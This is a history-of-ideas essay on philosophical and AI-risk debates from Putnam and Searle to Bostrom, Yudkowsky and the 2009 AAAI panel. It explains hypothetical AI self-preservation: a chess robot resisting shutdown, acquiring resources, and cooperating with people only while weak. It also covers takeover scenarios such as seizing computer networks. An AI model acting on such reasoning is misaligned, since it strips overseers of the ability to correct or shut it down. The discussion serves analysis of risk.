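Putnam found no good argument that the robot Oscar lacks consciousness. Some people say that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a record plays music, but Putnam replied that a robot raised among humans could invent a joke its programmer never thought of. Others say that a robot has no character of its own because somebody could reprogram it, but he answered that a surgeon might one day do the same to a person. He also objected that if we discovered that superintelligent beings had designed us and foreseen everything we say, these arguments would show that we are not conscious.

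But he found no good argument that Oscar is conscious. He imagined robots that build their own robots and wonder whether these have feelings. A robot philosopher who knew all the physical and psychological facts about the new machines would have nothing left to discover. Putnam thought we are in the same position with Oscar, so the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community. He preferred to include them, because discriminating against robots for their hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating against people for their skin colour.

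Putnam's view is hard to accept about pain, because if Oscar is suffering, our decision to leave him out will not make it stop. Putnam would answer that we have no reason to believe in any fact about Oscar beyond those in his physical and psychological description, but most people are sure that there is such a fact about themselves. In a comment printed with the paper, the philosopher Rogers Albritton thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

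Putnam expected the civil rights of robots to become a real issue sooner than people thought. *The Legal Rights of Robots*, written about twenty years after his paper, credits him with raising the issue first. The Sentience Institute, a research group, lists his paper among the earliest academic work on the moral standing of artificial beings. Later writers who cite it are mostly concerned with how people might mistreat machines, rather than with the danger machines might pose.

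### Rules without end

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that Putnam and others were "remarkably out of touch" with actual research. His RAND Corporation paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers' promises with their results. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

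Dreyfus thought the problem was more fundamental than bad programming, and used betting on horses to explain it. Usually the horse's age, its jockey and its past results are enough to decide a bet. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and there is no end to the facts that could matter. A computer could never finish checking them all, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their awareness and notice when one becomes important. Dreyfus drew on Descartes, quoting his argument from three centuries earlier that no machine could contain a separate arrangement for every occasion in life.

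Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, made a related argument about context. A knife means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. A computer needs a rule to identify the setting, but the clues are ambiguous until the wider setting is identified, which requires another rule. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, and so are always in a situation that already makes sense to them.

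The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none could exist. Papert was right. Dreyfus had a good case against rules that programmers write by hand, but he concluded that digital computers could not cope with ambiguity at all. Language models running on digital computers now cope with ambiguity after learning from many examples. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

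Dreyfus also wrote that the risk was "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings", who would come to think of themselves as machines. Yet a few pages earlier he quoted the researcher Satosi Watanabe, who held that a machine can pursue an objective as well as a man can once somebody has set it. That ability is enough for Norbert Wiener's war machine to sacrifice cities for points without understanding why people value the cities.

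Some later writers on AI risk have studied Dreyfus as a forecaster. *AI prediction case study 2*, from a project with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses his 1965 paper as one of several famous predictions about AI.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued that even if a program did everything its makers hoped, it would not understand what it was doing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs that answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he did not, although the story does not include this detail.

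Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rulebook in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, all of which he recognises only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another questions about it. With good enough rules, his answers match those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

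A common response, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it seems, because he assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding inside him, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

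Even if Searle is right, his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do. He stipulated that the room's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". If a Chinese speaker could talk an official into opening a dam by letter, so could the room. Searle also imagined putting the room inside a robot, where some symbols come from a camera and others move the arms and legs, without the man inside knowing this. One of the symbols could likewise launch a missile without his knowing it.

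Searle later overlooked this. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no real motives, so there is no real danger of them rising up and killing us. But the Chinese room answers questions without any real wish to do so. Stuart Russell made the point in *Human Compatible*, writing that if we examine a program and find that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that it is also conscious would not change our prediction.

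A conscious machine could also be harmless, as most conscious animals are. Consciousness matters more to other questions, such as whether switching off a machine would wrong it, or whether a world of machines without people would have any value. Good was considering the second question when he described a "zombie world".

### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked which jobs people should refuse to give to computers. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was disturbed when people confided in it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

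In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had set any limit on machine reasoning. He quoted his own book, which said he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. But he expected a computer's intelligence always to be alien to ours in some human matters, because it learns about the world differently from a child. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. He objected that they would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, describes how he distinguished deciding, which can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement.

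McCarthy could not see what was wrong with automated psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that cutting into the brain also "cures" some mental disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects, much as he thought many surgeons come to see their patients. He offered no evidence for this prediction beyond the comparison with surgeons.

Weizenbaum's kind of argument, that computers should not do certain jobs, has lasted better than Dreyfus's claim that they cannot, which a new program can refute. Weizenbaum also saw that computers' decisions would become difficult to challenge. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his 1972 complaint that no human would be responsible any longer for the machine's output. Wiener had suspected that some people wanted machines for this reason.

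Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook cites Weizenbaum's warning that speech recognition would make mass eavesdropping possible. Writers on extinction from AI have drawn on him less, since he wrote mainly about how computers that follow their instructions harm the people who rely on them.

### Making what we cannot imagine

Nuclear weapons gave philosophers a more urgent reason to think about the end of humanity. Günther Anders argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture. Fuchs calls this the "Promethean gap" in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. In 1956, Anders wrote that we can make hydrogen bombs but cannot adequately imagine the consequences, and can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn them enough (quoted in Dawsey 2026).

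Anders called modern people "inverted Utopians". *Fear of AI is nothing new* quotes his 1962 explanation that ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine, while "we are unable to visualize what we are actually producing". He thought belief in progress made this worse, because people who expect the future to keep improving find it hard to believe that it might end. His remedy was to practise being afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his advice to have "the courage to be afraid" and to feel fear in proportion to the danger.

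A study published in the 1990s provides some evidence for the gap. Researchers asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this study in a 2008 paper on how people misjudge global risks. His point closely resembles Anders's, but there is no sign that he got it from Anders.

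The remedy is less convincing, because we need to know how likely a danger is as well as how large. An asteroid that would kill everyone deserves less worry if it will almost certainly miss. Artificial agents are also an awkward case for Anders, because people had been imagining them in detail since Homer. The stories may have given people a vivid picture of the wrong thing, such as a revolt of metal soldiers, which would also be a failure of imagination.

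Anders did write about computers. In 1956 he told a story that American leaders had taken the decision about widening the Korean War away from General MacArthur and given it to an "electric brain". Whether or not this happened, it is close to the example Wiener used four years later. But early writers on AI risk had little chance to learn from Anders, whose main work had still not appeared in English when Fuchs reviewed it. The people who discuss him now are mostly critics of technology and historians of ideas about extinction.

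### The rule that doom should count for more

Hans Jonas and Anders both studied with Martin Heidegger, whose philosophy Dreyfus used against AI. Jonas is one of the few people who contributed to the debates on both machine minds and human extinction. In 1953 he criticised Wiener's account of purpose, arguing that a torpedo that steers towards a ship serves somebody's purpose but has none of its own. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he turned to the future of humanity, but he did not combine the two subjects in a theory of dangerous machines.

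The book's best-known rule is that we should give more weight to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss". Jonas argued that evolution makes small changes and can survive its mistakes, while technology makes large changes quickly. An established technology also gathers momentum, and people lose the freedom to turn back. His most important reason was moral. A gambler may stake his own money, but nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity, which includes people who cannot be asked.

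Jonas would reject a new technology that had a 99% chance of making everyone rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. He would do so without weighing the benefits against the risk, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He allowed leaders to take enormous risks to prevent a disaster, but not to improve a life that is already bearable. Victor Frankenstein reasons in much the same way when he destroys the second creature.

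The usual objection is that the rule can forbid everything, because someone can nearly always describe how an action might end in catastrophe and how failing to act might do so too. For example, Good first predicted doom without an ultraintelligent machine and later predicted it with one. If we must heed every prophecy of doom, we are forbidden both to build the machine and to refrain from building it.

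A defender could limit the rule to cases where one option is safe, and compare probabilities when no option is. This is sensible, but it brings back the calculation Jonas wanted to avoid. It also leaves the hardest question open, since people who want to build a dangerous technology often deny that going without it is safe. Jonas became influential in environmental ethics and debates about precaution, but writers on AI risk cite him much less often than Parfit.

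### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse extinction is than other disasters. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

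If we count only deaths, most people are right. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984. The first war would kill about 4.75 billion of them, and the second would kill only 48 million more.

Parfit pointed out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people were alive at any one time and each lived for a hundred years. Ten million people would be born every year, or ten million billion over a billion years. If the survivors of the first war recovered, nearly all of those lives would still be possible. The second war would prevent them all, a loss about two million times as large as the deaths in the first.

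The argument depends on the survivors' chances of recovery. If peace would secure this future and the survivors had only a 30% chance of rebuilding, the first war would destroy 70% of the future's expected value. The greater difference would then be between peace and the first war, as most people think. In this simple model, Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors have a better than even chance of rebuilding.

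A well-known objection is that people who are never born lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, the second war is worse only because of the last 48 million deaths and the grief and fear that go with them.

Parfit had a reply earlier in the same book. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, so that people live badly two centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so almost everyone alive by then would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, yet it seems clearly wrong. An outcome can therefore be worse without being worse for any particular person.

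This reply shows that the objection relies on too narrow an idea of harm. It does not prove that having no future people at all would be bad, because the resources example involves people who live badly, and extinction would leave no one. But Parfit also had a reason to think extinction bad that does not depend on counting possible lives. Extinction would end the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and he thought that people had only just begun to study ethics without religion.

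Parfit was writing about nuclear war, but his comparison applies to any cause of extinction, and the passage became one of the most quoted in the field. Bostrom quoted it in a 2013 paper arguing that preventing existential risk should be a global priority, and Toby Ord quoted it in *The Precipice* (2020), which ranks AI among the greatest existential risks.

### Leslie's list

The philosopher John Leslie brought the two debates together in *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of ways humanity might die out. Besides nuclear war, disease and asteroids, he considered several dangers from computers. They might start a nuclear war by mistake, or a network might fail after people had come to depend on it for survival, as in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". Machines more intelligent than humans might also replace humanity.

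The roboticist Hans Moravec had welcomed that last possibility in *Mind Children* (1988), which described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Leslie thought that whether it would be a tragedy depended partly on whether the machines were conscious. Answering Searle's question would therefore help us judge how much would be lost if machines replaced people, though not whether they will.

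Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries, from all causes, at about 30%. The physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument" influenced him. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and we start by giving the smaller number only a 1% chance. If each of us is like a random draw from everyone who ever lives, we are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion, as we are, if the smaller number is correct. Its chance therefore rises from 1% to about 91%. Many philosophers reject the assumption that we are like a random draw. Even if the argument works, we cannot learn from it whether machines or something else will cause the end.

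Leslie gave machines only a small part of his book, but the book reached the people who later made machines central to the study of extinction risk. Bostrom cited it in his 2002 paper on existential risks, a class that includes more than extinction, and Ord recounts that Bostrom wrote about this wider class after reading Leslie.

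## From stories to arguments about superintelligence, 1991 to 2014

In the 1990s, many of the people who took Vinge's forecasts seriously met on the Extropians' email list, which started in 1991. The Extropians were technologists, philosophers and enthusiasts who expected science to give people longer lives, better minds and homes beyond Earth. They named themselves after "extropy", a word invented to mean the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the list's members included Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson. Two younger members, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, did the most to turn the list's speculations into a field of research.

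Members argued about Vinge's Singularity, Hans Moravec's idea of copying a person's mind into a computer, and Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. In 1998 Bostrom, Hanson and others criticised Vinge's essay and Vinge answered them, so they had certainly read him. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the list with many important ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public, but it is harder to find out who first had each idea, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private and the public archive starts only in 1996.

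Ideas also travelled from the list into fiction. In a comment on Roots of Progress, one of the list's founders recalled Charles Stross saying that the ideas in his novel *Accelerando* came from years of reading the list.

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, posted to the list in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced his first long work on AI safety, a 740-kilobyte draft that had taken eight months. He also started his own list, SL4, for people who already took such ideas for granted. From 2006 he and Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, where in 2008 they debated whether one AI could suddenly overtake everyone else. The discussion forum LessWrong followed in 2009.

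Bostrom's most influential early paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, as Bostrom explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. It ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out, and the ranking reflects what Extropians read. Deliberate misuse of Drexler's nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down third. A badly programmed superintelligence is only fourth. Later, Bostrom imagines a copied mind of the kind Moravec described improving itself until it can impose its preferences on everyone else.

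### Turning against the films

Both men had learned to think about superintelligence partly from science fiction, but came to regard the genre as a bad guide. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the finished version of his draft, argued that Hollywood had trained people to worry about "exactly the wrong things". His main example was the robot revolt. In April he had called the idea "just plain silly" in a section heading, and by June he had changed the wording to "absurdity".

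His argument starts from evolution. Our ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where status helped decide who ate and who found a mate, so they evolved to resent exploitation and to overthrow chiefs. These emotions are too complicated to appear in a computer program by accident. An AI might still kill everyone, but it would not do so out of resentment or make a speech declaring that humanity's time was over.

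This is a good reason not to expect resentment in a program that people write by hand, which is how Yudkowsky expected them to build AI. It is a weaker reason when a system learns from human writing, which contains many expressions of resentment.

Yudkowsky also divided old tales about wishes into two kinds. In "diabolic" tales, such as those about contracts with the Devil, the being has wishes of its own and deliberately twists the words. In "golemic" tales, it fails to understand what the person meant. His golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper. He admitted in a footnote that both examples came from Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Feet of Clay* (1996), not from folklore. He thought too much discussion of AI safety consisted of adding clauses to a wish and then finding a way around them. People who decide to cross the street don't worry that they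 will carry out the decision by paving the street over, so he wanted to build an AI whose own wishes were good.

He conceded that two film clichés were fairly realistic. One was that a newly created AI could take over the world's computer networks in five minutes. His only reason was that people are bad at network security, which supports the claim that an AI could take over better than the claim that it could do so in five minutes.

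A year later Bostrom named the general problem "good-story bias". He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nobody replaces it. Such a film would be dull, so people rarely see one, and the possibility feels far-fetched. A war against robots feels more realistic because people have seen several films about one. Bostrom concluded that we might want to give more credence to boring futures and less to exciting ones.

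Bostrom added that this correction might raise the total probability of existential catastrophe, but it could also lower it. Suppose someone gives a robot war an 8% chance and sudden extinction a 2% chance, then halves the first and doubles the second. The total falls from 10% to 8%. If they had started with 4% for each, the same changes would have raised the total from 8% to 10%. Bostrom offered no measurement of how much films shift people's estimates, and he conceded that the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

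Yudkowsky developed the point into a general warning against treating fiction as evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his phrase for the mistake to a 2003 talk. He made the full argument in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. He illustrated this with a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

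The essay's most interesting argument is that nearly all the evidence required to establish a detailed scenario is needed just to single it out for consideration. One "bit" of evidence halves the number of possibilities that remain. If the scenario is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, it takes 98 bits to narrow these down to four, and only two more to pick the right one. A person who begins with "Will AI put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*?" has skipped the first step and is considering a scenario because a scriptwriter chose it.

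Yudkowsky thought that people remember films as if the events had happened somewhere else, even though they don't believe them, and he caught himself doing the same with a novel. When someone used a character from a Vinge novel to argue about brain implants, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that there was no such person. The character's misfortunes are not evidence of anything, though Vinge's choice to write them is weak evidence of what he expected.

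In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated how easily people picture other minds as human with old magazine covers of a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given the alien a human man's taste in women without asking why a creature with a different evolutionary history would share it. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, cites Yudkowsky on this kind of mistake, according to the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. By then the two had also written a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

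Both men rejected the films but were still influenced by them. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, explains a friendly AI by contrasting it with the evil AIs in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

### The mother in the burning building

 

In 2007 Yudkowsky also told a story of his own, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you cannot reach her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine that resets time until a suitable outcome occurs. The pump does not understand English, so you use a photograph to identify your mother and set the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air. The pump has a regret button, but it also avoids futures in which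 you press that button, so a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it.

With the pump, the probability of each outcome is its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset, scaled so that the results add up to 100%. Yudkowsky gave no figures for the fire, but suppose your mother ordinarily has about a 90% chance of staying inside, five metres from the centre, and a 10% chance that a firefighter carries her 30 metres away. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres.

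| An outcome's chance of escaping a reset | Stays inside | Rescued | Blown up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same at any distance | 90% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Doubles when the distance doubles | 60% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Grows tenfold with every ten metres | Under 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The goal is equally bad in the last two rows, but only the strong pump is likely to blow her up. The disaster therefore depends on the pump's strength as well as its goal. People could reduce the danger by building gentler machines, but the gentle pump still leaves her in the fire more often than not, and anyone trying to save her would be tempted to turn it up.

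Forbidding explosions does not solve the problem, because your mother may instead fall from a window and break her neck. Wiener's war machine had the same weakness. Yudkowsky then asked what you really want. You want your mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and you would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but perhaps not a stranger. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality". This is too strong for weak tools, since a ladder is a safe way out of a building and contains no morality, but it is more plausible for a device that can bring about almost anything.

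In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that people had misread the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people value. He wrote that the example is not about an AI, and that it shows how much information human values contain, and so how much a machine's goals would have to include. The misreading is understandable, because *Value is complex and fragile*, a retelling from 2012, uses the pump as a picture of advanced AI. The distinction matters because today's language models have largely overcome the golem's failure to understand. They can easily explain why nobody should blow up the building, but a machine can understand what people want without sharing their goals.

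### Danger without a villain

If an AI does not resent us, and understands what we want, it needs some other reason to harm us. Two arguments supply one.

The first is that intelligence and final aims can vary independently. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, which cautiously claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final aim. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final aim.

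The idea owes much to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. Hume thought that reason can tell us how to get what we want but cannot by itself make us want anything. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Bostrom acknowledged the connection but said his thesis did not depend on Hume being right. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, and Bostrom answered that even if he was, he could still be very clever.

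An opponent can reply that some things really are good, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and act accordingly. Yudkowsky believed something like this as a young man, when he wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. But it is doubtful that discovering what is good would move a machine to act on it, since plenty of intelligent people knowingly do wrong.

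A more damaging limit is that the thesis concerns only which aims are possible. It does not tell us which aims a machine will have after people have tried to train it to have good ones. The fact that a superintelligence could have any aim does not show that it will probably have terrible ones.

The other argument concerns instrumental goals. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to gain resources, unless its designers took great care. Bostrom's 2012 paper listed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present aims, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

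Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it expects to win a thousand more if it stays on. If people switch it off for good, it will win none. It therefore has a reason to stop them, although nobody gave it a wish to live. It has no such reason if people want to repair it overnight and it would win two thousand games afterwards, or if its goal covers only today's game. The argument applies best to machines with long-term goals and a realistic chance of success, which excludes most of the programs people use.

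Novelists and I. J. Good had already described machines that protect themselves, but Omohundro and Bostrom explained why machines with different aims might all do so. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the term "convergent subgoal" for a subgoal that such machines might share. One of his examples was cooperation with people, which would be useful to an AI with almost any aim while it was too weak to do without them. This reason to cooperate would disappear once the AI was strong, so good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

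Together the two arguments replace the villain with an indifferent machine that needs the same resources we do. In Bostrom's argument, control over people is only a means to some other end. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, misses this when he objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, since Bostrom would agree.

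### Paperclips and sparrows

Bostrom's best-known illustration appeared in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Paperclips suit the illustration because the machine has no grievance and no ambition that an audience could recognise, so malice cannot explain what it does.

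In an earlier version, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Yudkowsky attributed this scenario to sceptics in 2001. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a similar machine, which kills the person who asked the question. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines. The result shows that an AI can carry out the request without causing such harm, but it does not refute the thought experiment, which assumed a machine with the power to take planets apart and no goal except the proof.

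*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl could help them build nests, look after their young and watch for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on. Bostrom left the story unfinished and dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

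The fable makes a reasonable point about the order of work, and the sparrows' lack of an owl fairly represents the main difficulty. It is less fair about the danger, because it assumes that the helper will be dangerous unless somebody tames it. An owl bears sparrows no malice, but every reader already knows that owls eat small birds, whereas the arguments about aims and instrumental goals are supposed to establish that the helper would be dangerous.

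Both stories are fiction, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned against learning from fiction. But using a story as a counterexample is different from using it as an observation. One coherent case of a dangerous machine without hatred is enough to refute the claim that a machine can be dangerous only if it hates us, even if nobody has seen such a machine.

A thought experiment cannot show how likely its scenario is, how fast it would develop or whether ordinary training would produce such an aim. The paperclip machine also cannot prove that intelligence and aims are independent, because a reader who doubts this will also doubt that the machine is possible. Good-story bias applies to Bostrom's own examples too. A universe full of paperclips is absurd and easy to remember, so it probably feels more likely than duller failures that nobody has made into a story.

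### The charge of religion

Some critics think these arguments only restate much older stories. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had borrowed the structure of Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the parallels. The world is divided into mind and body, or software and hardware. People feel alienated because their bodies die and their brains learn slowly. They will enter a glorious new world by leaving their bodies and moving their minds into machines.

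The likeness is close, but Geraci's account is mainly about hope. The sudden extinction Bostrom describes has no judgement and no survivors, so it resembles the bleak modern idea of extinction more than Revelation. Yudkowsky's early work fits Geraci's account better. He wrote in 2001 that success could bring unlimited benefits and failure unlimited harm, and his short summary of the good outcome included an end to involuntary death. Bostrom openly acknowledged that such hopes have a long history, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with burial rites and fragments of religious writing.

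In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism. They grouped Extropianism with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and traced all seven to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that trying to build a machine that can do everything carries on the eugenicists' idea of a superior intelligence and harms people who are already badly off.

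Grba adds that one can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" in these stories without changing their meaning. He also points to a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Grba objects that Bostrom did not withdraw the email's central claim about race and intelligence. Grba also argues that the 2002 paper revives the eugenicist fear that less intelligent people will have more children. The paper lists this as a possible danger, but adds that test scores have been rising and that evolution is too slow for the danger to matter.

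The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for the laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had built harmony into the heavens, but astronomers accept his laws because they match how the planets move. Under Yudkowsky's rule about fiction, a resemblance to *The Terminator* or the Book of Revelation is not evidence against a machine takeover, just as a novel by Vinge is not evidence for one. Grba's substitution also fails for the better arguments. The claim about the chess robot depends on the robot's expected number of wins, and a reader can check each step of the argument without believing in anything supernatural.

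An argument's origin does matter when it explains why people never examined other possibilities. A sound argument about one danger does not show that it is the only danger, or the most urgent. The Extropians had read about single minds that quickly surpass everyone else. Nearly all the AI dangers in Bostrom's 2002 paper involve such a mind, whether it is a flawed superintelligence, a copied mind that takes over, or the first superintelligence under a small group's control. None involves many ordinary systems failing together. Bostrom knew his list was incomplete and included an entry for "something unforeseen" in each part, but those entries gave researchers no specific danger to study.

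In 2001 Yudkowsky required that a friendly AI not depend on any safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence, because such safeguards would eventually fail. He joked that a programmer who thought in terms of "controlling" the AI should lose their licence. The rule makes sense if machines pass quickly from harmless to superhuman, as Vinge expected. If they take years to do so, people also need safeguards that work only for those years, such as monitoring and restricted access. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* criticized the theory's advocates for writing at a great distance from practical work on AI, which may also have made that intermediate period easy to overlook.

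Grba's complaint that researchers on existential risk are mostly white men from rich countries is useful in the same way. It is a reason to ask which dangers a different group would have listed, though it cannot refute an argument about instrumental goals.

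## What the link with science fiction did to research, policy and public opinion

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned readers not to learn about AI from films. Other researchers worried that films had made the subject embarrassing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The last of the four possible reasons they suggested was that the idea had first become popular as "a science-fiction trope" and that the media still relied on such fiction, which deterred some academics.

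### Did fiction keep researchers away?

Critch and Krueger made a modest claim and gave little evidence for it. They named nobody who had stayed away. They cited an editorial by the astronomer Martin Rees and an interview with Stuart Russell for the idea's origins in fiction, both of whom discussed the danger in public.

Their other three reasons could explain the same silence. Human survival involves so many people that any one researcher would find it hard to pursue. Computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work might do. And most research that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. An engineer working on off switches could have described the work as preventing factory injuries for that reason, without being embarrassed to mention extinction.

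Critch and Krueger also quoted a 2016 survey suggesting that many machine-learning researchers privately took the risks seriously. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines came to outperform people at every task. Researchers may tell a survey things they would leave out of a grant application, so fiction could still have discouraged them from publishing their concerns.

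In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of their field. In its charge to the panel, AAAI promised a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

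Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the panel's results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three groups considered public fears "as popularized in science fiction for decades". It discussed I. J. Good's intelligence explosion alongside Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a technological paradise and popular stories about runaway robots. The panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", and doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

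This wording grouped Good's argument with film plots. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but did not explain it, so readers could not check whether the panel had an answer to Good's argument or merely disliked its association with science fiction.

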